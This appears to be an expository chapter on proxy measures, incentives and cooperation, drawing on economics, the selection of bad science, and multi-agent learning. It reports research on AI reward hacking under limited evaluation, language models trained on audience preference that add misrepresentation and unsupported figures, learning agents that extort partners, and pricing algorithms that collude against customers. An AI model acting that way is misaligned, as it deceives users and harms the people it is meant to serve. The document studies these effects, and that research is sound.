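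expected pay − C(t) − ½ r × (variance of pay).

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the burden of work depends only on total effort. An extra hour on one task then makes an hour on any other task more burdensome, so a higher bonus for test scores draws attention away from everything else. The school could reward curiosity too, but if its measure of curiosity is very noisy, a large bonus would make the teacher's income very unpredictable, and the risk term grows with the square of the bonus. The school therefore has to keep the bonus for curiosity small, which means keeping the bonus for test scores small as well.

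The case for rewarding one activity generally gets weaker as the activities that compete with it for time get harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even if the employer can measure one task well and the agent would respond strongly to a bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as a reason so many firms pay fixed wages. They also note that if the employer and agent have the same objective, the best bonus is zero.

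*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. Its agent puts some weight on its evaluation and some on what the designer really wants.

Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between tested skills and everything else, and h hours on either gives her pupils a gain of √h in that area. She values each unit of gain at 1, and gets a bonus worth b for each unit gained in tested skills. She does best by spending (1 + b)² hours on tested skills for every hour on the rest.

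| Bonus, b | Hours on tested skills | Hours on the rest | Pupils' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.00 |
| Any bonus, no concern for pupils | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.16 |

How a teacher divides her time depends only on the ratio of her bonus to her concern for her pupils. If the teacher with a bonus of 2 came to care twice as much about her pupils, she would divide her time like the teacher with a bonus of 1. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion is inevitable as long as the evaluation has any weight, but with a bonus of 0.1 the pupils lose only about 0.1% of their gain.

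A bonus may also get people to work longer. With a bonus of 2 and the same nine-to-one split, the teacher would have to work 12.5 hours for her pupils to gain as much as they did from ten evenly divided hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the job instead. One teacher could take the tested skills and get a strong bonus, while another teaches the rest for a fixed wage, so that the teacher with the bonus has no unmeasured work to neglect.

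Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as an AI agent gets more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If evaluators' resources grow only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of possible faults they can check shrinks towards zero. The harm depends on how important the unchecked faults are, and counting combinations doesn't measure that.

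### Selection without intent

A school can weaken its bonus or divide up its jobs, but a profession in which many people compete for few posts usually has nobody who can do either. A proxy can also reshape the work of such a profession even if its members don't respond to incentives.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes this argument about research methods. Laboratories differ in their methods, the methods affect who gets published and hired, and students learn methods from the people who train them. These facts meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, consequences for reproduction, and inheritance. All the scientists in the paper's model are honest, and none adjusts a method to further a career.

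Suppose, for example, that one hypothesis in ten is true and journals publish only positive results. A careful lab runs ten studies a year, each with an 80% chance of detecting a small effect that really exists (its statistical power). A quick lab accepts a power of 24%, which needs only about a fifth as many participants per study, so it can run fifty studies a year. Both labs use the standard test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect.

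| | Real effects published | False alarms published | Total papers | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 36% |
| Quick lab | 1.20 | 2.25 | 3.45 | 65% |

The quick lab even finds more real effects, but readers can't tell them from its false alarms. Suppose half of all labs are quick, and new labs copy existing ones in proportion to how many papers each existing lab has published. After one generation 73% of labs are quick, and after three generations 95% are, although no lab has changed its methods.

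The 24% is the average power to detect small effects that Smaldino and McElreath found across 44 surveys of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Power showed no upward trend, despite warnings since 1962 that it was too low. This lack of improvement fits their account, but it would also fit one in which scientists knowingly choose low-powered studies to get ahead. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, which is why they built the model.

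In the model, selection for output leads to poorer methods and more false discoveries. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) describes an attempt to rebuild the model without the original authors' knowledge. Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023). Each lab was supposed to have its own rate of replicating earlier work, but the program always used the initial rate, so a lab's own rate couldn't affect its success. They say their conclusions hold once the error is corrected.

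According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), bottlenecks in hiring and promotion are enough to start the process if getting through them depends on numbers that people can exploit.

The example of the six travellers also shows why caring about others may offer little protection from selection. Drivers who value a minute of other people's time at a tenth of a minute of their own will keep to the three-three split. But suppose they work for a taxi firm that regularly replaces its slowest driver with a trainee of its fastest. If one southern driver takes the new road by mistake, that driver becomes the fastest and the northern drivers become the slowest. The firm then replaces a northern driver with someone who has learned the shortcut, which brings back the 552-minute pattern. Selection stops there, because a third driver on the shortcut would have the slowest trip.

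### A model with both motive and selection

Braganza simulates 100 agents who all value the same goal and compete on a proxy for it. The simulation combines agents' motives with a process in which imitators of more successful rivals replace them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has motives but not this process. Smaldino and McElreath's labs are replaced this way but have no motives, so a scientist's wish to do good work can't affect the outcome.

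Each agent has a level of effort, e, and a practice, meaning a way of working that others can learn. The practice is an angle, θ. An angle of zero means that the agent works purely for the proxy. The goal lies at another angle, γ, and an agent with θ = γ works purely for the goal. The agent produces

proxy value = e cos θ

goal value = e cos(γ − θ).

The angle γ therefore measures how good the proxy is. At 45°, someone who puts ten units of effort into the proxy alone produces 7.1 units of goal value. At 90° the same effort produces none, and beyond 90° it reduces goal value.

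Agents choose their effort to maximise

g × (goal value) + (utility from competing) − e²/talent,

where g is the strength of their motive to serve the goal. The utility from competing depends on rank. A parameter c sets the share of agents who lose, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth on the proxy win. Winners gain d^0.88, where d is their distance above the threshold, and losers suffer 2.25 times d^0.88 for their distance below it. This curve comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

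In every round, the agents took turns adjusting their effort after looking at everyone's current proxy values. In the main runs, each loser then had a 10% chance of removal. A newcomer replaced each removed agent and copied the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a random change of typically 2°. Newcomers didn't inherit talent, which averaged 10. Proxy-oriented practices could therefore accumulate over the generations, but talent couldn't.

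Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with γ at 45° and no motive to serve the goal. Practices started evenly spread between proxy and goal, then drifted towards the proxy, faster when competition was stronger. But competition also made agents work harder, and output on both proxy and goal was highest when about 60% of agents were losers. With more losers than that, many agents gave up because the threshold was out of reach. Agents with goal-oriented practices tended to give up first, even if they were talented. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners did.

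Then Braganza set the motive at g = 1 and let the model run for 10,000 rounds. This time the drift stopped before practices became fully proxy-oriented, at a similar angle whatever the level of competition. Competition affected only how fast the agents reached that angle. After they reached it, performance on the goal was highest when only about 20% of agents lost. Stronger competition made agents less happy and reduced their total effort without changing their practices much.

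Braganza calls this state lock-in. All the agents value the goal and know that they contribute less to it than they could, but the system stays the same because any agent who does more for the goal does worse on the proxy.

### Why the drift stops, and why it doesn't stop sooner

In a simplified version, each unit of proxy value is worth 1 to an agent, whatever the others do. With γ still at 45°, talent at 10 and the motive at 1, the agent's best effort is 5 × (cos(45° − θ) + cos θ).

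| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure proxy) | 8.54 | 8.54 | 6.04 |
| 11.25° | 9.06 | 8.89 | 7.53 |
| 22.5° | 9.24 | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| 33.75° | 9.06 | 7.53 | 8.89 |
| 45° (pure goal) | 8.54 | 6.04 | 8.54 |

Agents who work only for the proxy produce less of it than agents at 11.25°, because they get less satisfaction from the work and put in less effort. Selection therefore settles at 11.25°. Without the shared goal as a motive, proxy value would be highest at 0° and practices would drift all the way there, so the goal limits the damage.

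But competition also limits what the motive can achieve. The best angle for the goal is 33.75°, where an agent produces only 7.53 on the proxy, compared with 8.89 for rivals at 11.25°. Doubling the motive's strength moves the resting point from 11° to 15°. Even an enormously strong motive couldn't move it beyond 22.5°, half the angle between the proxy and the goal.

Agents do better if they can choose their practices instead of only inheriting them. In the simplified version, they would choose 22.5°, exactly twice the angle that selection produces, and Braganza found roughly this doubling in the full simulation. So people who care about a goal can serve it better when they are free to change their methods, even if the competition stays the same.

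Braganza tested these results by replacing the curve for competitive utility with a straight line and by trying another rule for choosing which agents get copied. The drift still stopped short of the proxy, but moderate competition was no longer best. That finding depends on agents giving up when the threshold is far above them, which happens only with the curve. In every version, the resting angle depended mainly on the quality of the proxy and the strength of the motive.

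However, caring about the goal limits selection only because it makes agents work harder. If everyone put in the same effort, the proxy value would be e cos θ, which is highest at θ = 0, and selection would push practices all the way to the proxy however much the agents cared. Caring could then limit this shift only if agents could choose their own practices. It seems plausible that scientists lose motivation when their work becomes pointless, but a software agent may spend the same computing time on any task. The model also gives every agent the same motive and keeps the proxy fixed, and Braganza didn't fit it to data from any real profession.

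The simulation also suggests that the problem is hard to diagnose from inside the system. When γ was 90°, output on the proxy still peaked with about 60% losers, although the goal did best with far fewer. When γ was above 90°, adding the motive could lower output on the proxy while helping the goal, so a manager who looked only at the proxy would conclude that dedicated staff were a problem.

### Language models that compete for an audience

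El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers then picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, played all twenty, each with a different persona. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay faithful to its source. But the audience saw only the messages, so it could not reward accuracy, which corresponds to the unmeasured task in the multitask model.

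Training made the models more persuasive. With the second method, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5% of sales contests, 53.0% of election contests and 57.5% of social media contests. Llama's figures were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about new items for harmful content.

| Share of messages with … | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
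| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Unsupported figures (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts (social media) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama, which invented fewer figures in its social media posts after training. El and Zou classify unsupported figures as disinformation, including a post's death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78.

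The abstract makes these effects look larger and tidier than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The deceptive share of Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.3%, a difference of about four messages, and its sales hardly improved.

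El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%, but unsupported figures in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. The first two effects therefore look fairly robust, but the other two depend on the audience.

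El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with the second method. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. So the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for sales. However, the significance test treats the choices as independent, although each person made many of them. The participants also never received the products, so they couldn't find out whether a description was true.

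El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but their experiment shows only that a model can pick up misleading habits when the audience's preferences alone decide which of its messages are kept. They didn't let trained rivals respond to one another over several rounds, which a race would require.

### When competition corrects the proxy

Competition can also weed out bad measures. If a company rewards its staff for the number of calls they answer, whether or not they solve anyone's problem, its customers may leave for a company with a better measure. Braganza notes that economists often reason that firms with bad internal measures lose money and disappear, so the measures in surviving firms ought to be reasonably good.

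Braganza accepts this for firms but doubts that it works for whole systems. Markets select firms by profit, and academia selects labs largely by publications, but these measures are proxies too, and no rival market or academia replaces one that uses a bad proxy. A system can therefore consist of efficient firms and still fail to serve its purpose. The winners also often influence the criteria. Successful scientists, for example, largely decide what counts as good science.

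This is a strong objection to assuming that competition will fix its own measures. Still, whole systems have partial checks, such as replications, product returns and elections, that work to varying degrees. Suppose, in the example with two labs, that other scientists replicate some of the published papers, that replications always give the right answer, and that the original lab loses a certain number of papers' worth of credit for each failed replication. A penalty of about 2.4 papers cancels the quick lab's advantage if they replicate half of all papers, but the penalty has to be 122 papers if they replicate one in a hundred. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated.

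The same reasoning applies to El and Zou's three tasks. Someone who buys a phone case advertised as silicone can feel that it isn't, return it and warn others, so a seller who hopes for repeat business has reason to avoid false claims. But a reader who sees a wrong death toll will probably never check it. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication in a way their simulated audience couldn't.

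Rivalry over results therefore helps when people can observe the results, check them often enough and penalise whoever cut corners. The checks also have to come early enough. If a finding fails to replicate ten years after publication, students from the lab that rushed it may already run their own labs.

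## Long horizons and mutual trust

Outside checks such as replications and product returns can restrain agents, and agents who keep meeting can also restrain one another, even if each cares only about its own local proxy. Suppose the connecting road is open and the six drivers start from the three-three split, travelling every morning with no fixed end. Each plans to stay off the shortcut as long as everyone else does. If anyone uses it, all six permanently go back to driving selfishly, with two on each route. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger.

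A driver who keeps to the plan spends 83 minutes every morning. One who breaks it spends 81 minutes once and 92 every morning after that. The better choice depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next morning counts compared with this one. The driver keeps to the plan if

83/(1 − δ) ≤ 81 + 92δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 83 ≤ 81 + 11δ, so δ must be at least 2/11, or about 0.18. Breaking the plan saves a driver 2 minutes this morning but adds 9 minutes to every later one, so even rather impatient drivers keep to it. Their total travel time is then as low as possible, although none of them cares about the total.

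The calculation assumes that the others notice at once. Suppose they notice a driver on the shortcut only with probability p each morning. Using it still saves 2 minutes, but the later loss of 9 minutes a morning follows only with probability p. The driver avoids the shortcut if 2 ≤ 9pδ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 2/(2 + 9p).

| Chance of being noticed each morning | Lowest discount factor that works |
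|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 |

### What restraint depends on

Drivers can't respond to a defection they don't see. In the six-driver example, a southern driver who takes the shortcut adds 10 minutes to every northern driver's trip. Northern drivers would easily notice that delay on a quiet road, but they could also easily blame it on rain. The other two southern drivers have no reason to complain, because their long road has one fewer car and they each save a minute.

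The response also has to be credible. Going back to two drivers on each route is credible in one sense, because it is a Nash equilibrium. But it adds 9 minutes to each of the six drivers' morning trips, so they would all rather forgive the offender and start again. If everyone expects them to do that, the threat is a weaker deterrent. A shorter punishment is more credible. If the drivers always notice an offence, one morning of selfish driving is enough as long as δ is at least 2/9. If they notice one time in ten and δ is 0.9, they need three mornings.

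Finally, the same drivers have to keep meeting. If a driver cares about tomorrow as much as today but might move away each night, the driver's discount factor is the chance of staying. If the others always notice selfish driving, the driver holds back unless the chance of leaving exceeds 82%. If they notice it one time in a hundred, a 5% chance of leaving is already too high for the driver to hold back. A known last morning is worse, because nobody has anything to lose by driving selfishly that day, so everyone expects it whatever happens before. The same reasoning then applies to the morning before, and to every earlier morning back to the first.

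A public record can partly replace a stable group. *Observations on Cooperation*, a theoretical paper from 2020, reviews experiments in which people kept changing partners but could see some of each new partner's past actions. It reports that people who saw three to six past actions typically cooperated 50% to 75% of the time, and more often when they saw more actions.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

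A grim trigger works badly if agents make mistakes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players saw their partner's final move but not the one their partner had intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8.

With this error rate, at least one move is reversed in 23% of rounds, even when both players always mean to cooperate. A pair using grim triggers would therefore last about four rounds on average before the first reversal ended their cooperation for good, while the games lasted about eight rounds.

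The players adapted. Fudenberg and colleagues compared their behaviour in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium with behaviour in similar games without errors.

| | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 13–42% | 63–77% |
| Tried cooperation again after it had broken down | 6–28% | 18–33% |
| Used strategies that look back more than one round | 28% | 65% |

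Many players used rules such as "punish once after two defections". Relatively few used tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so retaliates after every accidental defection. The successful strategies were lenient, but a partner who knows that the first defection will go unpunished can take advantage of this.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* found that players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time when cooperation could be an equilibrium and 32% when it couldn't. Errors reduced cooperation only when they were frequent. In the version with the highest returns to cooperation, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with one error in sixteen moves and 59% with one in eight. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2016, which succeeded.

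### The folk theorem

The six drivers' restraint is an example of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Roughly, if a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player only has to do better on average than it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to hurt it.

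This covers many bad outcomes. Whatever the other five drivers do, a driver who knows their plans can find a route that takes at most 111 minutes. Suppose the custom is for four drivers to use the shortcut each morning and one to take each old route, with everyone taking turns. Each driver averages about 110 minutes, 18 more than if they all drove selfishly. This custom is an equilibrium if the drivers are patient enough and expect the others to punish anyone who breaks it.

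Selfish driving, at 92 minutes a morning, is also an equilibrium for any discount factor because, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, repeating the equilibrium of the single game is always an equilibrium of the repeated one. Folk theorems therefore show that people could cooperate but don't predict that they will.

### Trust as a belief and trust as an incentive

People use "trust" to mean two things. The first is an incentive structure in which each agent has reason to cooperate as long as the others do. The road network has this structure once δ reaches 2/11. The second is the belief that the other drivers will cooperate, and it determines which of the many equilibria the drivers reach.

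Trusting the others to cooperate does not help without a long-term incentive to do the same. If the drivers met only once, a driver who was certain that the other five would keep to the split would still save 2 minutes by taking the shortcut.

With the incentive in place, we can work out how confident a driver must be that the others will cooperate. Suppose the other five will either all follow the grim trigger or all drive selfishly, leaving the sixth a place on the shortcut. If they drive selfishly, the sixth driver's first trip takes 93 minutes off the shortcut instead of 92 on it. If they follow the grim trigger, staying off the shortcut adds 2 minutes on the first morning but saves 9 on every later one. The table shows how confident the driver must be for staying off to be worthwhile. The last column assumes that the five decide independently and that one selfish driver is enough to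 make cooperation fail.

| Discount factor | Needed confidence in all five | Needed confidence in each one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 42% |

At 0.2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but only drivers who are almost certain of one another will try it. At 0.9, the future is long enough that drivers will try it even with a lot of doubt about one another. Long horizons probably help mainly by making cooperation possible and reducing the trust that agents need before they start.

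Cooperation requires more confidence in each member as a group grows. Consistent with this, people in the experiments in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) cooperated less in larger groups. In a repeated game, they cooperated at the start 46.6% of the time with one partner, but 10.0% of the time in groups of four with the same stakes. At lower stakes, people cooperated at the start 71.9% of the time in groups of four and 45.7% of the time in groups of ten.

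### Promises that correct a distorted measure

Besides restraining agents, trust can let a group reward work that a local proxy leaves out. A manager often knows who has done good work but couldn't prove it in court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, show when a firm can reward such work with only a promise. Economists call such arrangements relational contracts, because only the value of the relationship enforces them.

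The 1993 working paper by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy gives examples of what happens without such promises. Sears paid the mechanics in its car repair shops according to the profit on repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. At the food company Heinz, managers earned bonuses only if profits rose from the year before, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid for services before receiving them.

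In the model, a worker chooses an effort a, which is the probability of making a contribution worth 1 to the firm. The effort costs the worker γa². The firm and the worker can both see whether the contribution came about, but a court can check only a second measure, which comes out positive with probability μa. The worker knows μ before choosing how hard to work. It averages 1, but on some days it is near zero and hard work doesn't show up in the measure, while on others a little effort makes a positive result much more likely. The variance of μ, written v here, represents how distorted the measure is.

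The firm pays a salary, a bonus β when the measure is positive, and a promised bonus b when the worker has made a real contribution. A worker who believes the promise chooses

a = (b + μβ)/(2γ).

The ideal effort is 1/(2γ) every day. A promised bonus of 1, with no bonus on the measure, would produce this effort. A bonus on the measure makes effort vary with μ, so a firm that can use only the measure does best with a weak bonus of 1/(1 + v).

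But once the contribution exists, the firm can save b by denying it. If workers never believe the firm again after a broken promise, it keeps its word only when

(profit per period with the promise) − (profit per period after breaking it) ≥ r × b,

where r is the firm's discount rate, so that δ = 1/(1 + r). This is the drivers' condition in another form, with a gain today on one side and a loss in every later period on the other. Baker and colleagues give an example with γ = 3, an outside job worth 0.02 to the worker, and no measure that a court can check. At a discount rate of 5%, workers can believe a promise of the full bonus. At 7% they can believe a promise of at most 0.89, and at 10% they can't believe any promise at all.

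### How a better measure can destroy trust

One might expect a better measure to help such a firm. It can do the opposite, because a firm with a good measure has less to lose from breaking its word. When paying on the measure alone is profitable, the largest believable promise is

b = 2 − 4γr(1 + v)/v,

capped at 1, and at 0 if the formula goes negative. With the same γ and outside job and a discount rate of 8%, the results are:

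| Distortion of the measure, v | Promised bonus | Bonus on the measure | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.024 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.059 |

As the distortion falls from 3 to 0.9, the promise disappears and the firm loses more than half its profit. The firm doesn't become as well off as it was at first until the measure is almost perfect. The drivers have the same problem. If roadworks cut the trip time under the selfish pattern from 92 minutes to 84 but left the other trip times alone, a driver who broke the plan would lose only 1 minute a morning afterwards. The discount factor would then have to be at least 2/3, instead of 2/11, for the plan to hold.

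The opposite happens when the measure is so poor that the firm would have to close if it relied on the measure alone. A slightly better measure then raises the value of the relationship without giving the firm anything to fall back on. At a discount rate of 9%, neither a promise nor a measure with a distortion of 5 would work alone, but together they support a promised bonus of 0.54 and a profit of 0.049.

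Anyone improving a metric needs to know what the agents would do if their informal arrangement broke down. If they could manage with the metric alone, improving it may remove their reason to honour the arrangement.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the model with several firms. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, workers received about half their pay for the number of items they produced and the rest as a year-end bonus that depended on their supervisors' judgement. These bonuses came to half the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so the temptation to cut them was large. But cutting them would have put at risk the company's productivity, which was more than twice the industry average. IBM, by contrast, gave up its promise of lifetime employment as its prospects worsened, and began to rely more on explicit measures for each business unit. The cases fit the model, but Baker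 and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and IBM's changes could easily have other explanations.

### Learning agents that come to reciprocate

People come to a repeated game with some idea of reciprocity, but learning agents have to discover it, and for a long time they didn't. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that independently trained agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma kept defecting. In 2018, researchers built agents that took into account how their own actions would change what the other agent learned. To the researchers' surprise, these agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

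The folk theorem explains part of the difficulty. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, note that permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, so a learning method has to reach a better one. They also offer an explanation of how agents that are aware of each other's learning do this. Such an agent first learns to extort a simpler learner, making it worthwhile for that learner to cooperate even though the agent often defects. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

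In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate through ordinary training if they meet enough different partners. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both agents got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple fixed players whose chances of cooperating after each possible outcome were set at random. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves.

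Agents trained this way came to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed one part of the setup at a time, agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents told at the start whom they were facing. The variety of opponents and the uncertainty about who they were mattered because they forced each agent to adapt to its partner during the game, which meant its partner could pressure it.

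The intermediate steps look much like those Meulemans and colleagues described. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to exploit it. With one of the two training methods, the new agent scored about 1.25 per round, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation. An agent would score about the same by defecting in a quarter of the rounds against a partner that always cooperated. That partner would still average 0.5, compared with 0 from mutual defection. When Weis and colleagues then trained two exploiters against each other, both moved towards cooperation.

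With the same training method, some pairs of exploiters cooperated at first but later went back to defecting, depending on the random starting conditions. The games also had only two players, who saw each other's moves without error, so they don't test whether agents could learn restraint in a large group where defections are hard to trace. The earlier calculations suggest that restraint is hardest in such groups.

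In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent models its opponent, learns both cooperative and adversarial strategies, and uses them to induce cooperation without changing the rewards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can also steer what a partner learns, either to exploit it or to benefit both.

### Commitments in place of a future

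Agents who will never meet again can sometimes make binding commitments instead. Each driver could leave a deposit and lose it if a camera catches them on the connecting road. A deposit worth 2 minutes of a driver's time is enough to deter drivers if the camera catches everyone, and one worth 20 minutes is enough if it catches one driver in ten.

Software agents have another option, because they can let each other read their code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for this idea in 2004. If each driver uses a program that takes the assigned old route when the other five programs are identical to it, and drives selfishly otherwise, the trip takes all six drivers 83 minutes. A driver who submits a different program faces five selfish ones and takes 92 minutes, so nobody gains by switching, even if they make the trip only once. Because the response is built into the code,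 it happens on the same trip, and nobody has to wonder whether the others will carry it out. But the programs must run the code that they show, and a rule this strict fails if two programs differ by a single harmless character.

### Cooperation against the people a group serves

Whether cooperation serves the group's aim depends on whom the group is meant to serve. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating well, but at their customers' expense. Two laboratories that quietly agree never to replicate each other's papers are also cooperating, but they harm everyone who relies on the results.

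Learning agents can fall into such arrangements without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than they would have under competition, although they couldn't communicate. They punished price cuts for a time, then gradually returned to high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found much the same when sellers couldn't observe each other perfectly. In that setting, a chance drop in demand could set off a price war, just as cheating could.

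Something similar seems to happen outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Their margins went up if both stations began to use pricing software, while adoption by just one of the two had no such effect.

Researchers disagree about whether the punishments keep prices high. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a more modern learning method, which could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where punishments didn't support the high prices, a seller could typically have gained only a few hundredths of a per cent by cheating.

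Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, are more sceptical. They froze trained Q-learning sellers and examined what would happen if one cut its price. The punishments deterred only price cuts that no profit-seeking seller would choose anyway. In their view, collusion survives because the sellers never try the profitable cuts. When they paired sellers from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%.

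The two studies use different learning methods, so both may be right. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right about Q-learning, the sellers that use it have something closer to a shared habit than to trust in either sense, because they have no effective threat and nothing that carries over to a new partner. A regulator could exploit this by making sellers change partners. But the drivers' restraint also depends on meeting the same people, so a rule that broke up every long relationship would end useful cooperation as well as harmful cooperation.

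### When the shared measure is wrong

Trust within a group does not by itself correct a mistaken aim, and it can help the mistake persist. For example, the six drivers who cooperate to keep traffic-counter readings low on the two long roads all use the shortcut, and each spends 136 minutes. If one of them switched to the northern route, that driver's trip would fall to 111 minutes and the other five trips to 125 each, reducing the total from 816 minutes to 736.

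But the switch would raise the counters from 0 to 51. Five drivers who trust one another to minimise that reading would think the sixth had betrayed them, and if they punished the switch, they would enforce the worse result. A selfish driver would help the group in this case. Drivers who cared only about their own time could never get stuck with the worse result, because no threat can keep them on a 136-minute trip when they can always find one that takes 111 minutes.

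Trust helps here only if the drivers use it to exchange information that the counters don't record. If they compare trip times and believe one another's reports, they will notice that something is wrong with the measure. They then still have to agree to give the trip times more weight than the counter readings.

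## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

The drivers who kept one another in check with threats still cared only about their own travel times. A designer of learning agents can instead change what they care about, by giving each agent a mixed reward:

own reward + w × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

The weight w sets how much a unit of another agent's reward counts compared with a unit of the agent's own. An agent is selfish at w = 0 and receives the full team reward at w = 1.

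On the road network, a small weight is enough. The first driver to take the shortcut saves 2 minutes but adds 28 to the others' combined travel time, so the three-three split is stable once w reaches 1/14, or about 0.07.

Drivers who start from the 552-minute pattern need a slightly higher weight than this to return fully to the split, but a lower weight gets them part of the way. With two drivers on the shortcut, one who leaves loses 1 minute and saves the others 29 between them, so one will leave once w passes 1/29, or about 0.03. The last driver stays on the shortcut until w passes 1/14. Between these two weights, the total is 524 minutes.

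### Why some games need more sharing

The required weight is the gain from a selfish action divided by the harm it does to everyone else. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) have players sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n players, this corresponds to a weight of w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). The paper calculates, for different games, the largest s at which cooperation is every player's best choice whatever the others do.

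| Two-player game | Largest gain from defecting | Harm to the other player | Weight needed | Share each can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, and a player gains by defecting only if the other also defects. By the same formula, the six drivers could each keep 14/19 (74%) of their own reward and still maintain the three-three split.

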